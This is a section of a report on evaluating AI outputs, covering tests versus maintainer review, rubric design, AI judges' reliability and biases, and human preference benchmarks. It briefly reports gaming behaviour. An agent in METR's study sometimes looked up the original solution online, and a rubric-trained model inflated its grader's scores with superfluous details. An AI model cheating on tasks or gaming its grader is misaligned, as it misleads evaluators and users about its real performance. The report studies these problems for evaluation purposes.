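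Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours for these tasks. Passing code was therefore useful, but the tests had missed much of what the maintainers expected. Most of those expectations were unstated requirements that the agent could have worked out from the rest of the project.

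The first study was small, and METR's staff had to guess what maintainers would accept. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers to review 296 AI submissions to three projects, without telling them who or what had written the code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check fixes for real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR used this figure to adjust the results for the maintainers' own inconsistency:

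adjusted acceptance = acceptance of the model's code / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Some rejected fixes had poor style, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

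The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the results as a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Newer models still struggle with some work that programs can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

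Faulty tests may also explain some of the gap. OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark because of flawed tests and leaked answers, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Maintainers miss problems too. In *Who Finishes the Job*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 AI-written changes that projects had accepted and found that the odds of one later needing a fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes to the same projects. Human approval is a better standard than the tests, but some faults appear only once people use the code.

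### A routine for the evaluator

To look for answers that pass the checks but fail the request, an evaluator can score answers to the request with and without its constraints, and read a sample of the answers that pass.

For example, the request might be "write a warm toast for my sister's wedding", and the constraint a limit of 100 words. The same judge should rate the answers written with and without the limit, using the same scale for how well each meets the request. The checker also tests the answer written with the limit. Suppose that, over 100 such prompts, a model passes the checks on 80, but on 30 of those its quality score is at least three points lower than without the constraint. The usual score is 80%, but only 50% of answers pass without a large loss of quality. Reporting both figures shows a problem that the average quality score might hide.

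Some of the 30 answers may have scored low because their constraints make a good answer harder to write. To check, the evaluator can write an answer that meets the same constraint and have the judge rate it too. If a person's 90-word toast scores 8 and the model's scores 3, the word limit doesn't explain the model's low score.

The evaluator should read the answers with the largest drops in quality, along with any that are unusually short or repetitive. Reading these helps find failures, but estimating how common failures are requires a random sample of all the passes. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen passes fail the request, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Before seeing the judge's rating, the evaluator should decide whether the person who made the request could use the answer. If the request specified a method, the evaluator also needs the log to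 check that the answer followed it.

Evaluators can also detect cheating from the log. In its first study, METR found that the agent had sometimes looked up the original developer's solution online, and excluded those runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that scores such runs as zero.

Evaluators can also look for gaps before testing any model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, built the original version of that benchmark. Each task's writer plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with deliberately bad code. The writer then produces a correct solution that differs from the expected one, to make sure that the scoring isn't too rigid. For the toast, the bad answer could be "sister" repeated forty times, which only the rubric items would catch. The valid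 but unexpected answer could be a toast in verse.

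## Scoring the remaining criteria with rubrics and AI judges

An AI judge would fail "sister" repeated forty times on the first rubric item, whether the text is a wedding toast. Whether it catches less obvious failures depends on how the evaluator words each item and how reliably the judge applies it.

### Writing and repairing an item

A first draft of a rubric for the toast might include these three items:

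1. Does the speaker express affection for the sister?
2. Does the toast include a detail that could only be about this couple?
3. Is the toast tactful about the past?

The first two are usable, because a judge can point to the words that satisfy each one.

The third item is badly worded. The evaluator wrote it to keep out Mark, the former fiancé, but the judge hasn't been told about him. Suppose a toast says, "After a few wrong turns, she has found the right man." One judge might call that tactful because it names nobody, and another might call it tactless. A better version is "Is the toast free of any reference, even indirect, to the sister's earlier relationships, including her engagement to Mark?" This tells the judge about Mark and gives it something specific to look for instead of a matter of opinion. The "wrong turns" line now clearly fails. A harmless joke about a crush at school would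 fail too, so the evaluator should ask the sibling whether the item has become too strict.

An AI can also draft rubrics if it has good material to work from. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a list of features that any good plan for reaching it would need. The lists included both requirements stated in the goal and unstated ones. Experts in machine learning rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan.

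To apply a rubric, the evaluator gives the judge the request, the answer and the rubric items, and asks for a yes or no on each item. Asking for all the verdicts at once is cheapest, but one verdict can then influence the next. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) first asked a judge for 11 ratings of a story together. The ratings were too similar to distinguish a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one, so they switched to a fresh conversation for each rating. Judges are also often too lenient. Goel and colleagues found that smaller models passed too many items until the prompt told them to list the plan's weaknesses first, which also brought their verdicts closer to those of a stronger model.

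### ComplexIF: programs and judges in one benchmark

AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, uses prompts and yes-or-no criteria written by people. Its prompts include single requests, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and standing instructions that a developer sets for every reply. An AI judge checks replies against the criteria, which can include tone or audience.

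In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) modelled half of a larger benchmark on AdvancedIF and used programs to check every constraint in the other half. For the program-checked half, they removed any demands about form from existing requests and had a model plan a user's side of a conversation on each topic. Another model then worked one to three of IFBench's constraints into the user's messages. A program discarded the task if this rewriting changed a number or a quoted phrase. A strong model then wrote the assistant's replies and up to eight final answers. The task was kept only if at least one of those answers met every constraint, so low scores can't be blamed on impossible tasks.

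For the judged half, Claude Opus 4.6 used 600 AdvancedIF prompts to write new tasks on other topics, each with a new rubric that has the same mix of item types. Programs still scored about a fifth of the rubric items, such as word counts. Scoring in both halves covers only the last answer in the conversation, so Xu and colleagues deleted 462 items about earlier answers.

| | Program-checked half | Judged half |
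|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Requirements per task | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20 |
| Example | Use each keyword a given number of times | Keep the persona of a tour guide |
| Single requirements met, average | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Tasks with every requirement met, average | 25.1% | 64.5% |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% |

The best of the 14 models thus met every constraint on fewer than half of the program-checked tasks. ComplexIF includes 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types, but each of the seven open models that Xu and colleagues ran on both benchmarks scored about half as well on ComplexIF.

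The number of constraints explains part of the difficulty. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual constraints they met hardly changed. If failures were independent, a model that met 37.5% of constraints would meet all three only about 5% of the time rather than 12.5%, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks and models. Conversation length made no difference between four and ten user messages, and models met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. Reasoning before answering helped a lot, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. In the main comparison, the commercial models used reasoning and most of the open models didn't, so the results understate what the open models can do.

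Different models lead the two halves, but the two rankings are similar overall, with a correlation of 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the most among the leaders, from sixth on the program-checked tasks to third on the judged ones. An evaluator choosing a model to write toasts should give more weight to the judged half, because tone matters more in a toast than the exact position of a keyword.

### The same answers under three judges

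Xu and colleagues had three AI judges score the same saved answers. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks on which each judge found that the model met every item.

| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8 | 68.1 | 69.5 |
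| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3 | 48.0 | 55.5 |

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models. The order barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two judges' rankings. A score such as "meets every item on 82% of tasks" therefore means little unless the judge is named, but all three judges ranked the same model first.

Claude Opus 4.6 has an advantage even when another model is the judge, because it wrote the judged tasks and their rubrics, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if Opus could meet every rubric item within eight attempts. The benchmark therefore excludes tasks that another model could solve but Opus couldn't. Opus's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 6 points when Opus is the judge to 1.6 when GPT-5.5 is, and the selection of tasks might account for the remaining 1.6 points.

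Although the ranking is stable, the judges often disagree about single items. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the items that programs couldn't decide, but about 90% of items passed, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.53 to 0.64. The disagreements probably average out over thousands of items, but they matter when someone needs a verdict on one item, such as a sibling who wants to know whether a toast hints at Mark.

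### Finding violations

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges against human verdicts. They collected 6,011 answers from 16 models to 842 instructions. Where no program could check a constraint, two students independently decided whether each answer met it, and an inspector settled disagreements. The answers met 74.6% of the constraints.

Because most constraints pass, a lazy judge can look good. Wen and colleagues therefore scored judges separately on recognising constraints that an answer met and on catching violations. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For violations, it is

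F1 = 2 × violations correctly flagged / (all violations flagged + all actual violations)

If 25 toasts hint at Mark and a judge flags 20 toasts, 15 of them correctly, its F1 is 30/45, or 0.67. The last column of the table shows how well each judge ranked several answers to the same instruction, measured by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, violations | Ranking |
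|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 in the first column and zero in the second, so Llama 3.3 70B did no better than such a judge at recognising constraints that an answer met. The strongest judge scored close to people in both columns but was further behind them in ranking. These judges are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

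Constraints that set a style, situation or role were harder to verify than objective ones, and judges did worse as answers got better. Both findings suggest that judges will struggle with the toast, since most of its rubric items concern style and a good model's mistakes will be subtle. The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because Wen and colleagues removed instructions with ambiguous constraints. Judges ranked answers better when they checked the constraints one at a time than when they compared whole answers, which supports using a rubric where the requirements are clear.

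Raw agreement is misleading when nearly every answer passes, so an evaluator testing a judge on the item about Mark should include many toasts that fail that item.

### Judging whether a story is any good

AI judges seem to agree with people less about quality than about whether a text meets its requirements. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six open models the same story briefs either all at once or in pieces over several messages. For 30 pairs of the resulting stories, one person and an AI judge each decided which story followed the brief better and which was better written. The judge agreed with the person on 63.3% of pairs about following the brief and on 40.0% about quality. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.544 for following the brief and 0.078 for quality.

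Thirty pairs are too few for a precise comparison. The percentages correspond to 19 and 12 pairs, with 95% confidence intervals of about 46% to 78% and 25% to 58%. Only one person rated each pair, so a rater with unusual taste would also make the judge look wrong.

In another part of the study, three people rated the stories in 50 other pairs from 1 to 5, and they barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality. Yet AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the three people's average rating for structure, and 0.44 for originality. Averaging cancels out some of each reader's personal taste, so a judge can predict the average better than it predicts any one reader. This makes AI judges useful for ranking models, but less useful for predicting what a particular reader with firm opinions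 will like.

The judge was also fairly consistent about quality. When Singh and colleagues reversed the order of the stories, it made the same choice about quality for 83.3% of pairs, compared with 76.7% for following the brief, even though it agreed with people less about quality.

Tutone and colleagues found even weaker agreement. They collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five AI models, and asked 115 people to rate them on 11 qualities without knowing who wrote them. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same stories. On the human-written ones, its scores for surprise were essentially uncorrelated with people's (0.01). The highest correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, or richness of detail, which is probably the easiest of the 11 qualities to see on the surface. The correlation for overall creativity was 0.23.

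Part of the weakness comes from the judge's high scores. It gave the human-written stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise and 4.90 for creativity, which leaves little room to distinguish good stories from bad ones. The human ratings were also noisy, with about 2.2 ratings per story. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human-written stories were machine translations. Llama 3.3 is also old, and its IF-RewardBench scores show that it is a fairly weak judge. The result is good evidence against using this judge in this way, but weaker evidence about AI judges in general.

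The judge also gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity and originality. People rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, giving the AI stories 3.27 and the human ones 3.16. Tutone and colleagues call the judge's bias self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for AI-written text.

Even that preference isn't universal. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human-written plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI-written ones 2.02. On average, its scores agreed with the researchers' labels, which were "creative" for the human plots and "uncreative" for the AI ones. But when they counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, Claude recognised just 3 of the 150 human plots. The labels are crude too, since a person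 can write a dull plot.

The judges were also unstable. A judge given the same text three times was consistent only 40% of the time. When the prompt asked whether a solution to a practical problem was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. An evaluator can test for this by writing each item both ways, then discard any item whose verdict depends on the wording.

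Measures that need no judge don't solve the problem. The Creativity Index scores a text by how few of its phrases also appear on the web. It gave human plots 0.72 and AI plots 0.53, but scored unconventional and conventional solutions almost the same. Tutone and colleagues found that it had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. It would probably give "Marriage is a journey" a low score, which is fair, but misspelling a cliché would raise its score. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds the text, hardly distinguished creative from uncreative examples in any of the three fields Lu and colleagues tested.

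### Where judges come closer to people

Results are better in some kinds of professional work. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to compare research proposals and had two people check a subset. A model trained to predict citations agreed with people 76.7% of the time about which proposal would have more impact, while the two people agreed with each other 80.0% of the time. GPT-5.1, which was also shown the most similar published papers, agreed with people 72.4% of the time about which proposal was more original, compared with 86.7% agreement between the two people.

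The judge of impact was almost as good as a second person, but the judge of originality was 14 points worse. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of work from 44 occupations, had a result closer to the one for impact. Its automated grader matched experts' choices 66% of the time, and experts matched each other 71% of the time. Few judges could reach 100% agreement with people who disagree among themselves, so the judges in both studies look mediocre against that standard.

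An AI judge's agreement with experts should therefore be compared with the experts' agreement with each other, but a judge that comes close to that rate may still make clear mistakes. If two experts agree 71% of the time and a judge agrees with them 66% of the time, its disagreements may be mostly on close cases, or it may repeatedly miss something obvious to both experts. An evaluator can find out by looking at the cases where all the experts agree and the judge doesn't.

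Expertise and detailed rubrics don't guarantee good agreement. Goel and colleagues had human experts and a panel of three leading models compare research plans using the same guidelines. The panel's majority verdicts agreed only weakly with the experts' majority verdicts, with a kappa of 0.297. The researchers consider verdicts from such a panel noisy for single plans but useful in aggregate.

Research proposals are probably easier to judge than toasts because they state their aims and methods, and a judge can compare them with earlier papers. Whether a toast is moving depends on the speaker, the couple and the guests, and the judge has no direct knowledge of them. This is an inference, since no study here tested wedding speeches, but it suggests trusting a judge much more on "Does the toast mention how they met?" than on "Is the toast moving?"

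### Order, length and a judge's own writing

Evaluators also have to guard against AI judges' preferences that have nothing to do with the rubric. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice on auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. According to the article, Google warns that judges can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. They can also miss unsafe answers and favour models related to them.

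The effect of order is the easiest to handle. The evaluator shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgements and is seldom necessary with recent judges, but Singh and colleagues' judge changed its choice often enough to make it worthwhile for stories.

Length and layout are harder to test, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A fair test changes the presentation and keeps the content. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University that ran this test on GPT-4o, now an old model. Changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, and rewriting the answer as a comprehensive list reversed it 39.4% of the time.

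A rubric can make the preference for length worse, since a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each item. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer when they trained a model on rubric scores, and penalised any plan over 750 words. The 100-word limit in the toast's specification serves the same purpose. Goel and colleagues' limit didn't stop the model from exploiting the grader in other ways. After about 120 training steps, the scores from the model's own grader kept rising but began to diverge from a stronger judge's scores. The plans had started including superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores.

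Researchers disagree most about whether judges favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own text from text by people or other models. When the researchers trained models to change this ability, those that recognised their own text better also favoured it more. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose its own answers in 68%.

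When a judge model prefers its own answers, it is important to compare its choices with people's, because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. But this comparison can't show whether the judge is biased towards its own answers or prefers a style that it also writes in. A model that tends to prefer tidy, thorough answers will write them and also choose them, whoever the author is. On factual questions, a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the mistake, and it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

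Using a stronger judge may not reduce self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones often showed more of it. Clear criteria may help more. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference. A judge presumably has less room for taste when a program could check the result.

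The results from ComplexIF on self-preference are mixed. GPT-OSS 120B scored its own answers 2.8 points above the other two judges' average, but it was even more generous to two unrelated weak models, so Xu and colleagues saw no clear self-preference. Claude Opus 4.6's scores look more like self-preference. It scored its own answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 8 points above the other judges' average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's less than 5 points above. This would fit a preference for the Claude family, although Opus scored nearly every model leniently.

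When an AI judge scores stories, its general outlook may matter more than its model family. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, compared judges trained to have different characters. They scored identical stories differently, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Choosing a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution against self-preference, but the scores still depend on one judge's taste. Averaging several judges' scores reduces that problem unless the judges share the same taste, in which case the evaluator needs human votes to correct them.

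### Two leaderboards for creative writing

EQ-Bench Creative Writing and Lech Mazur's story benchmark both use AI judges to rank models as writers. In the third version of EQ-Bench's test, from 2025, each model answers 32 writing prompts three times. A Claude model scores the pieces against a rubric, then compares them in pairs with pieces by other models, and the published ranking comes from those comparisons. To deal with order and length bias, the test shows each pair in both orders and cuts long pieces to a maximum length. It doesn't deal with a judge's bias towards its own writing, since the only judge is a Claude model that also ranks Claude's stories. The Hemingway-bench team, which relies on human readers, has criticised the test.

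Mazur's benchmark uses seven judges to avoid relying on any one. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model writes 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. The judges answer 16 questions about each story's craft and how well it incorporates the elements. Until August 2025, a model's score was its average mark on a scale from 0 to 10. The shared elements and similar lengths make the stories easy to compare. But the average combines instruction-following with quality, so a dull story that uses all ten elements neatly could score as well as a gripping one that omits the object.

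In later versions, the judges compare two stories at a time instead of giving each a mark out of ten, and a statistical model turns their choices into ratings. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem that Tutone and colleagues had with Llama, which gave so many stories full marks that the scores couldn't separate them. A judge that would give two stories 5 out of 5 may still be able to choose between them.

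A drawback of the new ratings is that a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its stories stay the same. Epoch AI needs scores on a fixed scale for its index of AI capabilities, so it stopped updating its data for the benchmark when the marks disappeared.

The same choice arises with the toast. Pairwise comparison is the natural method if the sibling has two good drafts and wants the livelier one. But to decide whether a draft is fit to read out at all, the evaluator needs a fixed standard, because the better of two drafts may still mention Mark.

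## Collecting human preferences between creative outputs

Two rows of the toast's specification still have no score: whether the toast sounds like this sibling and whether it is moving. Suppose two drafts pass every check and rubric item. One tells the story of the delayed train in plain words, and the other turns it into a long comparison between marriage and the railways. The evaluator now has to ask people which draft is better, and the result can depend on whom the evaluator asks and how.

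### Who should judge

Someone who asks a model for a toast to their sister knows their own way of talking and what makes her laugh, and will have to say the toast aloud. Nobody else can judge as well whether it sounds like them. But one person's choices are weak evidence about which model writes better toasts for everyone else. A crowd of strangers can supply thousands of votes cheaply, and professional speechwriters know what works with an audience, but neither group knows the family.

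The best-developed case for using experts comes from psychology. In 1982, Teresa Amabile set out the *consensual assessment technique*, in which people who know a field rate a set of works for creativity without being given a definition of it. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) explains that objective criteria for creativity are hard to state and may not exist, but that people who know a field can still recognise creative work and agree about it. Amabile's working definition is therefore that a product is creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

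The judges should all have some experience of the field, and roughly the same amount. They should work alone, without training or set criteria, so that any agreement comes from their own judgement. With a rubric, by contrast, the author decides in advance what counts. The judges should compare the works with each other rather than with the masterpieces of the field, and each judge should see them in a different random order. On a new kind of task, they should also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, to show whether "creative" means more to them than "well made".

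Agreement alone doesn't make judges right, since people who know nothing about poetry can agree about poems. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate 205 short science-fiction poems from 1 to 6. Other students had written the poems, with ten minutes for each. The nonexpert students scored higher than the poets on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of a panel's consistency (0.94 versus 0.83).

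But alpha rises with the number of judges. If *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two of them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The results imply that *r* was about 0.12 for the students and 0.3 for the poets. Ten students would therefore reach an alpha of only 0.58, and it would take 30 or more to match ten poets. Even then, the students' ratings would be consistent with each other but different from the poets'. The two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.22, and both averages were steady enough that noise explains little of the disagreement. The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09.

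There must therefore be a separate reason to prefer experts when using the technique. Kaufman and colleagues' reason is that experts have the final say on what a field values. This is a convention, which literary prizes also rely on. Hennessey and colleagues accept that such judgements hold only for a particular time and place. For example, a panel of speechwriters may share a passing taste for self-mocking openings, and their scores would treat that taste as a measure of quality.

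The evidence on other kinds of work is mixed. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reviews studies in which novices and experts agreed more about short stories than poems, and in which their ratings of films correlated very highly. In some of Amabile's own studies, artists rated collages no more consistently than other people did. Toasts are probably closer to films than to poems in this respect, because most adults have heard several wedding speeches. Cseh and Jeffries also found no settled rule for how much experience a judge needs or how many judges are enough. A common recommendation is five to ten judges, but studies have used from two to 134.

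### Setting up the comparison

Judges shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the order of the answers should vary at random. Other details of presentation also affect the vote. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes users cast during ordinary conversations in the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, although some unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the preference for slower ones.

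An evaluator can remove the effect of loading time by showing both answers only once they are complete. Showing both as plain text removes the effect of formatting, which makes sense for a speech but not for a web page. For the toast, having one person read both drafts aloud would be even better, because the guests will only hear it.

Judges can rate each answer or choose between two. Rating is quicker when there are many answers, since a judge can rate ten toasts with ten scores but would need 45 choices to compare every pair. However, people use scales differently, so one judge's 4 may mean the same as another's 3. Choosing between answers avoids that problem but doesn't show how much better the winner was. Design Arena, a voting site for AI-made designs, reduces the work by showing four outputs in pairs, then matching winners and losers until the votes rank all four.

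The wording of the question matters because it can change the right answer. The sibling might say that the railway toast is more creative, that the plain one is better written, and that they would rather read out the plain one. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) gave marketing professionals a similar choice, and describes the task both as judging creativity and as picking the response they would choose in a real review. A marketer who finds one campaign more original but the other easier to sell to a client would answer those two questions differently.

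The time that judges take also varies widely. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, a 2025 study of creative phrases, professional writers spent two to three hours on each batch of ten passages of about 400 words, or 12 to 18 minutes per passage, and earned about $100 per batch. A visitor to a voting site may spend a few seconds. Some faults are noticeable only on a careful reading, such as when a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair.

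Finally, the evaluator has to decide what judges can do when neither answer is clearly better. Forcing a choice adds noise, because people pick at random or by position. Bhat and colleagues let participants say that the two responses were too similar or that they weren't sure. Scale AI's users can vote "both good" or "both bad". They can also skip a comparison, but only before they see the answers, so nobody can drop a pair because of what it contains.

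Scale AI's ranking treats any tie as half a win for each model, so a tie between two good toasts counts the same as a tie between two bad ones. "Both bad" votes are worth reporting separately. If judges reject both toasts in 30% of pairs, that is evidence about the models' absolute quality that a ranking can't provide.

### Arena, Hemingway-bench and MineBench

On Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the same visitor picks the better reply or calls a tie. The vote therefore reflects requirements the visitor didn't write down. For example, someone who requests a toast for a sibling, and whose family hates teasing, will vote against a toast that teases.

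The drawback is that each visitor asks for something different. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, which holds 128,287 votes of this kind, different pairs of models almost never answered the same prompt. A model may therefore win more often partly because it received requests that suited it, and only a large number of votes evens this out. Votes are also hard to check afterwards, because only the visitor knew what they wanted.

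Hemingway-bench has professional writers judge responses to other people's requests. Surge AI, which runs it, recruited screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors, who made more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which models had written the responses. Some prompts reflect everyday uses, such as bedtime stories and emails to landlords, and others are deliberately hard, such as writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. The writers compared two responses at a time and explained their choices. They scored the responses overall and on eight specific qualities, including implicit intent, instruction-following, coherence and humour.

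Separate scores for instruction-following and implicit intent can reveal when an answer follows the literal request but misses what the user wanted, which a single vote between answers would not show. One request was for a casual thank-you to a child's school, to go with a gift of coffee. A model's losing answer included the line "May it warm your fingers the way your kindness warmed our hearts". It was a thank-you, as requested, but the judge thought metaphors like this were awkward in such a setting and might suit an awards speech.

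The eight scores may be less independent than they look, however. A judge who dislikes a toast may mark it down on everything, including instructions it followed. Amabile's technique tests for this by analysing statistically whether the ratings move together. If implicit intent and overall quality always rise and fall together, a separate score for intent adds little. Unlike Arena's visitors, expert judges also have to guess what a stranger wanted.

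In MineBench, models receive a description and must build it out of blocks, as in the game Minecraft. According to SourcePulse's *minebench*, they output the blocks' coordinates in JSON, or call a simple building tool when the list would be too long. A program can read this output perfectly but can't score it, so people compare the builds on the site, two at a time, without knowing which models made them.

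Suppose the prompt is for a three-tiered wedding cake. A program can check that the JSON is valid, that every block is inside the permitted space, and that no two blocks overlap. It could also check that each tier is narrower than the one below. These checks don't establish whether the result looks like a cake or a stepped pyramid. A person can usually tell at a glance, so the score depends on taste even though the output is structured.

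An older project, MC-Bench, works similarly, except that the models write code that places the blocks. Digital Watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests* reports that a high-school student, Adi Singh, created it to make model comparisons more intuitive. Voters learn which model made which build only after choosing. They judge the build, not the code, so they don't consider whether the model wrote an elegant algorithm or listed the blocks one by one. FavTutor, a tutorial site, quotes the project on a unicorn that GPT-4.5 made by listing the blocks.

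*VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) runs models' code in Unreal Engine, a program for making 3D games, and supports both automated measurements and human assessment of the results. Measurements suit tasks with a definite geometry, such as building a sphere of a given size, but people are needed to judge whether a model has built "a cosy cottage".

| | Arena | Hemingway-bench | MineBench |
|---|---|---|---|
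| Source of the request | The voter | Surge AI | The project |
| Judges | Any visitor | Professional writers | Any visitor |
| What they compare | Two answers | Two pieces of writing | Two displayed builds |
| What they record | A winner or a tie | Overall quality, eight separate scores and reasons | A winner or a draw |
| Main weakness | Nobody else can check what the voter wanted | Judges must guess what the person wanted | Votes ignore anything the display hides |

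### Where groups of judges disagree

Bhat and colleagues at Springboards.ai compared the preferences of marketing professionals with those of AI judges. They recruited 678 practitioners through trade bodies and collected 11,012 comparisons between outputs from 16 models, all now old. The prompts asked for consumer insights, campaign ideas or "wild" ideas for 100 brands. Three AI judges then compared the same pairs in both orders, each using three sets of instructions.

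The AI judges ranked the models differently from the professionals. Depending on the type of prompt and the instructions, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.24 to 0.63 with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, 0.17 to 0.57 with GPT-4o, and 0.04 to 0.34 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bhat and colleagues conclude that such judges can't replace expert review. Ordinary creativity tests didn't predict the professionals' ranking any better. One test asked models for uses of everyday objects, such as a bicycle inner tube, and an AI judge's originality scores on it had a correlation of only 0.33 with that ranking.

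Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human ranking. The professionals saw little difference between the models, and the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. If the votes were spread evenly, each model appeared in about 460 comparisons for each type of prompt, so its win rate had a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Most of the differences were no larger than that, so a second panel of marketers might also have ranked the models differently.

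The professionals' preferences also differed by country, so even an expert ranking depends on which experts take part. Those in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries.

Surge AI reports that the EQ-Bench creative writing test, which uses a Claude model as its judge, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". Choosing randomly between two answers would give 50%. But Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automated judges fail. The phrase "as little as" also suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know the number of comparisons and how often Surge's writers agree with each other.

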